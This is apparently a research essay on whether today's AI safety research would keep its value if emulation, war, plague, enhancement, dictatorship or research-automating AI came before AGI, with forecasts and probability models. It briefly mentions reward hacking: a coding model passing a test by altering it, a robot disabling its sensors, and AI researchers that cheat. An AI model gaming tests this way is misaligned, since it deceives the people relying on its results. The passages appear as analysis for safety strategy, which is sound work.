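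Ord imagined someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI and then learns that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have worked better, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. An extra hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. He was least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knew involved a head start of only a couple of years.

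These figures were based on a long wait. Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. Even by those dates, a third or more of the wait is now over, so nearsightedness should be a weaker reason to delay than it was. A transformation before AGI would strengthen that reason again, even if it didn't delay AGI, because a researcher ten years from AGI may have no idea what form it will take if a war or a society of emulations comes first.

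Growth has a different weakness, because it takes time. Money invested at 5% a year grows by only 16% in three years. Someone who expects a transformation soon, and AGI soon after, has less reason to recruit students and more reason to do the research herself.

Ord made an exception for early research that helps with the other effects. Such research can show whether a risk is real, win academic respect, and give a movement something concrete to point to. In 2026 the effective altruism forum featured its copy of the essay, originally from the Global Priorities Project, and asked whether people had divided their effort well since 2014. One reader replied that the movement was still short of talent and influence, and had repeatedly diverted people and money from projects that were helping it grow. This is only one person's impression, but it supports Ord's advice.

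### Simplified problems

In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, Shlegeris suggested getting around nearsightedness by studying simplified problems that assume almost nothing about what AGI will look like. One such problem is how to safely use an infinitely fast computer on a USB drive. The computer can run any machine-learning method, or search through every possible program for the one that scores best on some test. Using it safely can't be harder than using machine learning safely, because it can do everything machine learning can. Yet Shlegeris didn't know how to use it safely to find a drug for a particular disease, and he wasn't even quite sure how to make a million dollars on the stock market with it.

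If researchers solve the simplified problem, part of the solution may apply to real systems. If they fail, they learn that their prospects on the real problem are poor. Shlegeris also proposed studying a perfect "function approximator", an idealised neural network that learns any pattern from labelled examples. When a student wanted to simplify further by treating the AGI as a human, Shlegeris thought this made the problem too easy, because most humans won't try to kill you.

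Solutions to such problems should apply to almost any AGI, including one built after a transformation. Shlegeris thought safety methods should never depend on particular facts about machine learning, since those facts might stop being true as systems got smarter.

Matthew Barnett's objection, that safety depends on small details of a design, is most damaging here. He added that he knew of no real system that people had made safe only through long abstract reasoning beforehand. He thought computer security came closest, but that people could have developed its mathematics alongside the computers, and that attackers don't usually get in through a conceptual mistake.

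Shlegeris could think of only one technical problem that people had usefully solved decades early: encryption that resists quantum computers. He suspected the cryptographers had done it for fun. It's a better example than he allowed, because the US standards agency adopted the first such methods in 2024, before anyone had built a quantum computer that could break ordinary encryption. But a student pointed out that cryptographers at least had a fairly precise definition of a quantum computer. Nobody has a similarly precise definition of AGI, especially AGI that arrives after a major transformation.

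The puzzle about the USB drive also doesn't by itself justify the advice to work on it. Any safe way of using machine learning would also be a safe way of using the infinitely fast computer, because you could run the same method on it. The solution to the simplified problem might therefore depend on a detail of real systems, such as the text they learn from, that someone studying only the simplified version would never think of.

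### Research that builds a field

Research can be useful even if nobody ever applies its results. The talk listed two such benefits, training people and earning developers' trust, and Rohin Shah added in a comment that research can also influence strategy. He argued that nobody wants an unsafe AI system, so if research makes it clearer which systems are risky, people become less likely to build them, even if the technical problem remains unsolved.

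Shah therefore didn't need to assume three of Shlegeris's five claims: that thinking ahead can do good, that people will use good solutions, and that Shlegeris's own research is the useful kind. He didn't explain why he still counted "AGI is fairly soon and the next big deal" as decisive, though whether AI comes next obviously matters to a field trained to study AI and trusted by AI companies. Shlegeris agreed that these benefits were plausible and important. He thought a research community was more likely than his own results to affect the world in 50 years.

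80,000 Hours' *building the field of ai safety*, a guide from a careers charity, reports that the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. It attributes part of this growth to public interest in language models and much of the rest to deliberate recruiting and training. BlueDot Impact, with a staff of seven, has taught more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time on AI safety. Even if its courses made each of those 1,000 only 10% more likely to join, they would have added almost 100 people to the field.

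In *the case for ai safety capacity building work*, Asya reports a 2023 survey by the funder now called Coefficient Giving. Of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, 60% named a programme or organisation that the funder supported among the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups were named most often, by 25%. The funder was surveying the results of its own grants, and the sample mostly missed people who had tried these programmes and then gone into other work, so we can't tell from the survey how often the programmes work. The results do suggest that the programmes reached many of the people who stayed in the field.

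Shlegeris has also become more enthusiastic about field-building. In 2020 he listed it among his "lame" reasons for doing research early, but he later told Asya that MATS, a training programme Stanford students started part-time, had helped produce a huge amount of safety research he was glad existed.

### The shift to language models

Between about 2018 and 2022, AI research turned towards large language models, which learn mainly by predicting human text. Many safety researchers had expected something more like a game-playing agent that learns from rewards. This shift is the nearest thing to a real test of whether safety research stays useful when the kind of AI it studies changes.

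Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues had described five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), using an imaginary cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- It might earn its reward by switching off its vision so that it sees no mess.
- Its owner might have time to check only a small part of its work.
- It might try something dangerous while learning, like putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
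- Habits it learned in a factory might be dangerous in an office.

Most of the problems on the list still apply to language models. A model that writes code can pass a test by changing the test, much like the robot switching off its vision. People still struggle to check long pieces of AI work, and models still behave badly in situations unlike their training. Dangerous experiments during learning became a less central problem, because a language model learns mostly from existing text. The proposed solutions lasted less well. For example, researchers had tested penalties for side effects in small simulated worlds, but these never became a standard part of training language models.

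One solution that did last was learning from human preferences. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip was better. One neural network learned to predict the answers, and another learned to behave in ways the first would rate highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

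The method needs only someone who can say which of two results is better, so researchers could replace the clips with writing. By 2022 OpenAI had used it to train a version of its GPT-3 language model to follow instructions. People preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

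Shlegeris once had to choose between working for Christiano and working for MIRI. When he asked, Christiano said his work would be four times worse at MIRI. He still chose MIRI, partly because its research suited his programming skills and partly because he thought Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were all much smarter than him, which made it "two to one" for MIRI. By the time of the talk, he had moved towards Christiano's views in many ways. He couldn't describe his own research there because MIRI kept most of its work private.

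Eleven months later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) announced that its main private project, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". The project had looked for new foundations for AI that people could make safe without relying on gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that neural networks learn by. Soares wrote that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main effort. MIRI didn't say whether Shlegeris's work was part of it.

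This is weak evidence about transformations. Soares blamed progress that was too slow given how soon AGI might come, and he was unsure whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. He didn't mention language models. A project that would have failed anyway has little value even if AGI comes next, so its V0 is low, but that isn't evidence about r. Even success might not have been enough, because the leading companies already relied on gradient descent.

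The staff adapted better than the project did. Some left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to new experiments. In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it should drop any old belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong.

The shift also made part of the problem easier. According to *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, people once had no clear idea how to teach human values to the kind of AI they expected. Language models then picked up a good understanding of those values from human writing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher, said they now understand human values "fairly innately". A method designed in 2015 to teach values from scratch would have been much less needed by 2023, even if it worked. But an AI can understand what people value without acting on it, so methods for checking what a model will do remained useful.

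Shlegeris's rule about avoiding particular facts did badly in this test. Christiano's method used the neural networks of its day and lasted because developers kept using neural networks. MIRI's project avoided them and produced little that anyone could apply. Relying on current technology worked well from 2017 to 2026, but the approach depends on that technology staying in use.

### Why a change within AI is a mild test

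The shift to language models changed the AI systems but left almost everything else in place. The same companies and universities kept working, the same researchers could read the new papers, and they had several years to adjust. The field also grew about thirtyfold, so more people could use older results. In terms of the formula, the shift mostly tested fit and hardly reduced reach.

Preference learning also helped create the world in which it was useful, because it made language models much better at following instructions and so easier to sell. Today's research could similarly influence what people build after a transformation, but only if they know about it and have a reason to build on what today's developers did.

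*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) observes that experimental work has come to dominate safety research, and that much of it studies language models because they are the most generally capable systems and may well direct future agents and robots. This focus is sensible if AGI comes next, but it leaves the field more exposed to a change of method than it was when researchers disagreed about what to study.

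For some transformations, though, the test may underestimate how well today's safety research would fit later AI systems. A plague could kill half the world's researchers without changing how neural networks work, and the survivors might resume work on the same designs.

### Enhancement, war and dictatorship

Genetic enhancement, nuclear war and lasting dictatorship, three of the transformations that came up in Shlegeris's talk, would affect safety research in very different ways. The table gives rough guesses at the share of its value that research would keep after each, assuming somebody still builds AGI eventually.

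| | Genetic enhancement | Nuclear war | Lasting dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 1 | −0.6 to 0.2 |
| Experiments on current models | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.6 to 0.2 |
| Training of researchers | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.1 to 0.6 | −0.3 to 0.2 |
| Institutions and rules | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.2 | about 0 |

**Genetic enhancement** of intelligence would be the least disruptive transformation, because children take so long to grow up. If parents chose embryos for much higher intelligence in 2026, the children would be about 25 in 2052. Libraries, laws and research groups could survive until then, and a safety researcher who is 30 now would be 56 and able to teach the new generation. Experiments on the models of 2026 would probably be badly out of date. Theory would last better, but the new researchers might quickly rediscover much of it. A method that worked on adults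 could have these effects much sooner.

**Nuclear war** would mainly reduce reach. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared how German science was affected by the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists and by the Allied bombing of their buildings. Losing 10% of the scientists reduced research output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss was long-term. Losing 10% of the buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and it later recovered.

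If the same holds for AI safety, its researchers matter more than its offices. If a war killed 90% of people at random, about 100 of the field's roughly 1,000 specialists would survive. The real number would probably be lower, because many of them live in a few large cities. But equipment matters more for experiments on large models than it did for most science in the 1940s. A university can put up a new building in a few years, but replacing advanced chips would depend on a handful of factories with suppliers all over the world.

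Theorists need much less to keep working. A comment on *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* suggests that a poorer world might favour safety research over AI development, because building AI takes far more capital than most work on making it safe. If a war delayed AGI by 50 years and a few theorists could continue, their work might be worth as much as before or more. Rules would lose the most value, since a law against unsafe AI has no effect once the agency that enforced it is gone.

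The same proposal is to store the field's research in many places around the world and to prepare refuges where researchers could farm and continue their work. Paper should last more than 500 years in good conditions, and CDs perhaps 50. Microsoft's Project Silica storage is meant to last more than 10,000 years, but survivors would need advanced technology to read it. A commenter noted that a millimetre of corrosion hardly matters to a thick steel beam but would erase lettering cut a tenth of a millimetre into the steel. No archive would preserve the intuitions that experts never write down. Papers on how to make AI safe also often explain how to build it.

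The retained share is a poor measure for an archive like this, because the archive is worth almost nothing if AGI comes next. It makes more sense to compare the work needed to make the archive with the work it can be expected to save. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a war comes first, a 10% chance that someone then finds and uses the archive, and a saving of 1,000 researcher-years if they do. The expected saving is two researcher-years, so the archive is worth making if it takes less than that to make.

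**A lasting dictatorship** could make safety research harmful. Much of this research aims to make AI do what its operators intend, and the operator would be the dictator. Suppose a technique reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point in any world, but the future under a dictator is worth only a fifth as much as a free one. The technique then keeps 20% of its value. If it also makes the regime one percentage point less likely to fall, and a fall would restore the rest of the future's value, the technique does net harm equal to 60% of the good it would do in a free world (20% − 80% = −60%).

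These figures depend heavily on who rules. Shlegeris thought there was at least a 70% chance of things going very well if most American billionaires could simply rule the world, though he hoped for something better. The dystopias he feared, with immortal rulers and perfect surveillance, would presumably be much worse. Such a regime could stop rival AGI projects, which would give its own researchers more time to be careful. But it could also dismiss researchers it distrusted, as the Nazi government did, and rewrite any rules that limited its own use of AI.

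*Misalignment or misuse?* asks which alignment techniques raise the risk of people misusing AGI on a catastrophic scale, and by how much. The answer probably differs between techniques. A method that makes an AI obey whoever controls it would help a dictator a great deal, whereas one that lets outsiders discover whom an AI secretly serves might help people stop a dictator from taking power. That second method would be worth little once outsiders could no longer use it.

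## How likely is it now that something else comes first?

Estimating *p*, the chance that another transformation comes before AGI, requires forecasting when AGI will arrive as well as how likely the other event is. If nuclear war has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year, it has a fair chance of coming first if AGI is a century away, but almost none if AGI is two years away.

### A race between two rates

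Suppose AGI arrives at a constant average rate of *a* per year and a rival event X at a rate of *x*. X comes first at time t if it happens then and AGI hasn't arrived yet, which has probability e^(−at). Adding up over all possible times gives

P(X before AGI) = ∫₀^∞ x e^(−xt) e^(−at) dt = x / (x + a)

In 2020, Shlegeris estimated a 70% chance of AGI within 50 years. If AGI has a constant annual rate of arrival, *a*, then 1 − e^(−50a) = 0.7, so *a* is about 2.4% a year. Another transformation with a rate of 0.5% a year would then come first with probability 0.5/2.9, or about 17%. If AGI instead has even odds of arriving within three years, *a* is about 23% a year, and the other transformation comes first only about 2% of the time. Its chance of happening in any given year is the same, but there are likely to be far fewer years before AGI.

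The odds of emulation coming before AGI depend only on the ratio of the two rates. If AI doubled the speed of both neuroscience and AI research, emulation and AGI would both come sooner, but the odds of either coming first would not change.

The formula assumes that both rates stay constant and that neither event affects the other. Emulation breaks the first assumption, as it did in Tarsney's model. It may also break the second, because emulation research could spill over into AI, as Bostrom worried. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that, for this reason, solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems of emulation would be quite bad. Money spent to raise *x* might therefore raise *a* too.

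### When do forecasters expect AGI?

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, moved its forecast dates much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such an AI would meet Shlegeris's definition of AGI if it were cheap enough.

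Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. The change was mainly due to an outside estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. The group extended the trend in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. It published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

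The same group had moved its dates the other way the previous winter. Its original 2025 scenario had superintelligence arriving in 2027, and its December 2025 update moved that to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. A forecast that moves this far twice in about a year is clearly sensitive to the latest evidence, so its exact year deserves little trust.

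Other forecasters expect AGI soon, though with less confidence in 2027. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that on 25 November Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. In Patel's podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028.

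In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil's two figures don't fit a constant rate. A 20% chance in about two years works out to 11% a year, and at that rate the chance would reach 50% by about 2033. The figures are for different events, but together they suggest that he sees some chance of a sudden acceleration soon and otherwise expects a long wait.

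The table shows the chance, under each forecast, that a rival with a rate of 0.5% a year comes before AGI. I've treated each forecast as a constant rate for AGI, although some forecasters were predicting something a little weaker or stronger.

| Forecast | Chance that the rival comes first |
|---|---|
| Legg: 65% before 2028 (provisional) | 0.5% |
| Lifland and colleagues: 35–65% before 2028 | 0.5–1.3% |
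| Christiano: one in three within a year | 1.2% |
| Alexander: 50% by 2034 | 5% |
| Erdil: 50% by 2040 | 9% |
| Survey of AI researchers: 50% by 2047 | 13% |

The survey is the weakest evidence, because researchers answered it in 2023, before most of the recent progress. But people still disagree after seeing newer evidence. Sarma and colleagues noted that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

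### How close is brain emulation?

Researchers have complete wiring maps of a fruit fly's brain, but not of a mouse's. A map finished in 2024 covers the roughly 140,000 neurons of an adult fly's brain. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 600,000 times as many as a fly's.

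Brain mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that each neuron in the first worm map cost about $16,500, compared with roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote that report, expects costs to keep falling. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he recalled a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that checking the traced neurons alone would cost $7–21 billion. He now thinks the mapping could take about five years and $100 million. Researchers can swell brain tissue to 20 times its normal size and photograph it with ordinary light, label each neuron with its own colour, and use AI to correct the tracing.

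A wiring map doesn't show how strongly neurons affect one another or how those effects change, so researchers also have to record the living brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured every electrical spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. Data on both wiring and activity from the same animal are also extremely rare. Zanichelli and colleagues expect researchers to map ever-larger brains well before anyone can record all the cells in them, so modellers will have to infer much of what neurons do from their structure.

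Computing power is less of an obstacle than this missing knowledge. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, taking about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. But according to Asimov Press, they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the real number of connections.

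### The fly that Eon "uploaded"

In March 2026, a San Francisco company called Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its video shows a virtual fly following taste cues towards slices of banana, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and then eating.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. When the virtual body touches sugar or dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in a model of the fly's brain. The program then calculates how activity spreads through the wiring, reads the output of a few neurons that normally send commands to the body, and turns that output into movement, which changes what the fly senses next.

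The company openly described the limits. The fly's brain only chooses among a few behaviours, and separate controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, move its legs. The team set by hand how strongly each command neuron affects actions such as turning. Input from the eyes barely affects what the fly does. Hormones, internal states such as hunger, and learning are largely missing, so the fly can't remember where it found the banana.

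Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reported that these details sharpened neuroscientists' objections, and that some accused the company of misleading conduct. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with an experiment described in The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*. Her team connected a simulated fly body to the wiring of a worm and used reinforcement learning to train the combination to walk. If a simulated fly body can walk with a worm's wiring, realistic walking is very poor evidence that anyone has copied a fly's brain correctly.

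The Berkeley brain model that Eon used is better evidence, because its activity roughly matched recordings from real flies when researchers fed it simulated sugar signals. The model is still far from reproducing a whole fly, let alone a person.

### When might human emulation arrive?

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Schons was more cautious: if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he expected a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He said the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could push human emulation into the 2090s. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*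 gives Anders Sandberg's median date for whole brain emulation as 2064.

The 2026 memo on the cost of ems, discussed earlier, suggested that even Schons's dates were probably for emulating a generic brain that couldn't learn, rather than for making a lasting copy of a particular person. Such an emulation might be a great scientific achievement without causing a major transformation.

Emulation also has far less money and labour than AI. Fewer than 500 people work on it directly, and the memo put its funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI gets hundreds of billions. AI can help trace neurons, but Schons doubted it would speed up every step, because people still have to cut, stain and photograph tissue.

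To compare these dates with AGI timelines, suppose emulation can't arrive before 2045 and then has a constant rate of about 3.6% a year, which gives even odds by 2064. The chance that it comes first is the chance that AGI still hasn't arrived in 2045, multiplied by the chance that emulation then beats AGI. The second chance is *x*/(*x* + *a*), where *x* is the yearly rate for emulation and *a* is the rate for AGI. If AGI has even odds of arriving within three years, the result is 1.2% × 14%, or about 0.2%. With Erdil's median of 2040, it is 39% × 42%, or about 17%. Erdil's date is for full automation, which might come later than AGI, so 17% is probably too high.

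### Plague, nuclear war and genetic enhancement

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, has published some of the best recent estimates of the risks of plague and nuclear war. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, or about 0.24% a year. The median skilled forecaster gave 1%.

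In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Progress toward AGI may therefore also make such an epidemic more likely.

Most of those epidemics would be too small to count as an earlier transformation. COVID-19 killed millions of people, but AI companies kept making rapid progress, and a safety plan from January 2020 would still have made sense in 2023. If one in ten of the epidemics were large enough to matter, the higher estimate would put the chance of one that large at 0.15% a year. Adding the experts' figure for nuclear war brings the total to about 0.4%, so the 0.5% in the earlier examples is a reasonable round number.

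Genetic enhancement is unlikely to come first because it is slow. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated that choosing among a couple's embryos with the genetic scores available then would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Better scores would increase the gain, but children conceived now won't be 25 until the early 2050s. If AGI has even odds of arriving within three years, the chance that it still won't exist by 2052 is about 0.25%. With Erdil's median, the chance is 28%, so enhancement could come first, but only if the gains are large and many parents want them.

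The next table combines a 0.5% annual chance of war or plague with the emulation dates above. It leaves out genetic enhancement and dictatorship because they have no comparable estimates.

| AGI forecast | War or plague alone | Emulation alone | Any of them first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds within 3 years | 2% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Even odds by 2040 (Erdil) | 9% | 17% | 22% |
| 70% within 50 years (Shlegeris in 2020) | 17% | 38% | 44% |

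Someone who is unsure which AGI forecast to believe should work out *p* under each one and take a weighted average of the results, rather than average the forecasts themselves. If she gives the first row's forecast an 80% chance of being right and Erdil's 20%, her *p* is about 6%, and more than two-thirds of that comes from Erdil's row. So even if she thinks AGI will probably come soon, most of the chance that another transformation comes first comes from the possibility that AGI takes longer than she expects.

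### What a long halt would change

All these estimates assume that people keep developing AI. If they stopped, *a* would fall to zero until they resumed, but the rival events could still happen. The next table assumes that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within three years after development resumes.

| Length of halt | War or plague first | Emulation first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 3% | 0.2% |
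| 20 years | 11% | 17% |
| 40 years | 20% | 60% |

A halt of a year hardly matters, but one of 40 years would make emulation the favourite.

Most proposals from inside the AI industry are for short delays. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2* in November. thezvi reported it, along with several other recent proposals, in *AI #197* on 4 December. Amodei wants laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposes a general pause, and even four such waits would add only about a year.

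Others want to stop for longer. Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano argued that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance they need to stop when it matters most. In September, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress (cited in the reading list for The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*).

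Whether a halt changes the order depends on what it stops. A ban on superintelligence might still allow AGI that is only as capable as a person. A limit on large groups of AI chips might stop emulation too, because a single emulation could need 10,000 chips or more. Genetic enhancement doesn't need large groups of chips, so a strict limit on them would help it overtake both AGI and emulation.

### Making people smarter first

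Some people want another transformation to come first. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, and suggested enhancing human intelligence as a possible way forward during the ban. They argued that people will get only one real attempt at controlling a superintelligence, because a failure would kill everyone, so researchers would have to know in advance whether their method would work. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that today's researchers were nowhere near being able to do this, but that much smarter people might be.

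Yudkowsky and Soares's plan resembles Hanson's case for leaving the problem to people who know more, but Hanson expected the delay to happen anyway, while they want governments to create it. Their plan also avoids the problem that a transformation could speed up AGI and safety research equally, as long as the ban holds while the enhanced researchers work.

The ban might have to hold for a long time. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 27% chance of lasting the 26 years until children conceived now were ready to help. At 1% a year, the chance would be 77%. A safe way to enhance adults would make the plan much easier, but nobody has one yet. Enhanced people might also disagree about whether to end the ban, and being smarter wouldn't necessarily make them more careful.

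### Would it help to spend more on emulation?

The 2026 memo considered whether a philanthropist should fund emulation research before AGI arrives. Its author expected AGI to come first, probably within five to ten years, because emulation looked decades away without AGI's help. With that help, researchers might build an em in about a year. But ems would then be far more expensive than AI that did the same work, so the author thought they could matter only if governments had agreed to a moratorium on further AI development.

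In that case, spending $100 million now might make ems available about 0.3 months sooner, or nine days. This helps only if the moratorium would have collapsed during those nine days. Let *h* be the monthly rate of collapse, T the 12 months needed to build ems, and Δ the 0.3 months saved. The chance is approximately

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

which is highest when *h* = 1/T. Even then it is only 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9%. A very stable moratorium would last until the ems were ready anyway, and a very unstable one would collapse long before. The author used 0.3% as a more realistic figure.

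The memo then gave a 10% chance that ems would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that the world could agree on a moratorium. It assumed that having ems in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying everything together,

0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3 in a million

so $100 million would reduce the risk by 0.0003 percentage points. The first $10 million would do about five times as much good per dollar, because it would save half as much time for a tenth of the cost.

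This calculation is for a moratorium that starts after AGI exists. If governments stopped AI development earlier, researchers would have to build ems without AGI's help, which could take decades. The memo estimated that $1 billion was 10 to 50 times the world's current annual spending on emulation. The field couldn't use that much quickly, but over a 30-year halt the money might bring ems forward by years instead of days. Anyone who expects such a halt has a much better reason to fund emulation than the memo's figures suggest.

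The saving is only nine days because the author expected AGI to redo most of the work. By the memo's estimate, even 20 years and $3 billion of emulation research before AGI would save only three months afterwards. This is Shlegeris's argument with the roles reversed, since AGI now comes first and emulation research loses its value.

Accepting this about emulation research does not commit someone to accepting it about safety research if ems came first. AGI could supply a huge amount of cheap research labour, while ems at the memo's prices could not, so ems would replace much less of the earlier work. The deadlines also differ. People can finish emulation research with AGI's help after AGI arrives, but they need enough of the safety research to be ready before they can trust that help.

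## Does AI short of AGI count as the earlier transformation?

War, plague or emulation probably won't transform the world before AGI if AGI is only a few years away. But AI that can do much of the world's research, though not all human work, will almost certainly come before AGI. If that counts as an earlier transformation, *p*, the probability of one, rises from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent, and the value of today's safety research depends almost entirely on the share of that value that would remain after the transformation.

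### Would plans survive it?

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse gave the best reason to think that many plans wouldn't survive. They argued that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. To show how this would affect institutions, they imagined the last hundred years compressed into ten. At that pace, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, and a five-year plan would have to survive fifty years' worth of change.

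On the other hand, automation comes in steps, and people can revise their plans after each one. Shlegeris also seems to have counted things very close to AGI as part of AGI, since he gave that reason for dismissing a fast algorithm for P = NP as a rival to AGI.

Shlegeris later made his own plan in *A freshman year during the AI midgame* (2023). He divided the future into a four-year "midgame", in which AI companies build systems they don't expect to transform the world, and a three-year "endgame", in which they build systems they do expect to transform it. He used this timeline for planning, but thought the midgame would probably last longer. In the endgame, he would probably work at or closely with an AI company and use safety techniques that already existed. His plan ended once AI had "transformed the world unrecognizably".

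By his own test, heavily automated research isn't quite a "big deal", because he could plan for the years when it would arrive. But his plan had little detail, and he wasn't even sure whether Redwood Research should still exist by then.

AI short of AGI would also affect safety research differently than emulation or war would. The systems that automate research will probably be similar to the first AGI, so a safety method that works on them has a good chance of fitting AGI too. The bigger threat to the value of today's research is that AI could do the same work itself. As with emulations, a result that the new researchers would find anyway loses most of its value. But a method for catching AI researchers that cheat could be three times as necessary as before. If it were just as likely to reach developers and 90% as likely to fit their system, it would be worth 1 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 times as much.

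### What AI can do in research now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, reports how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

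OpenAI was observing ordinary work, so nobody gave the March and October agents the same tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reported the company's warning that part of the improvement may come from researchers delegating different tasks. If the researchers had learned which tasks to keep for themselves, the success rate would have risen even if the agents had not improved.

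An AI program also did the scoring. In an earlier round of the same work, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the program rated whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out the unclear cases. In that round, a person had to step in at least once on over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a fixed set of tasks instead. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, which are mostly in software and have checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an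 hour. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in less than two years.

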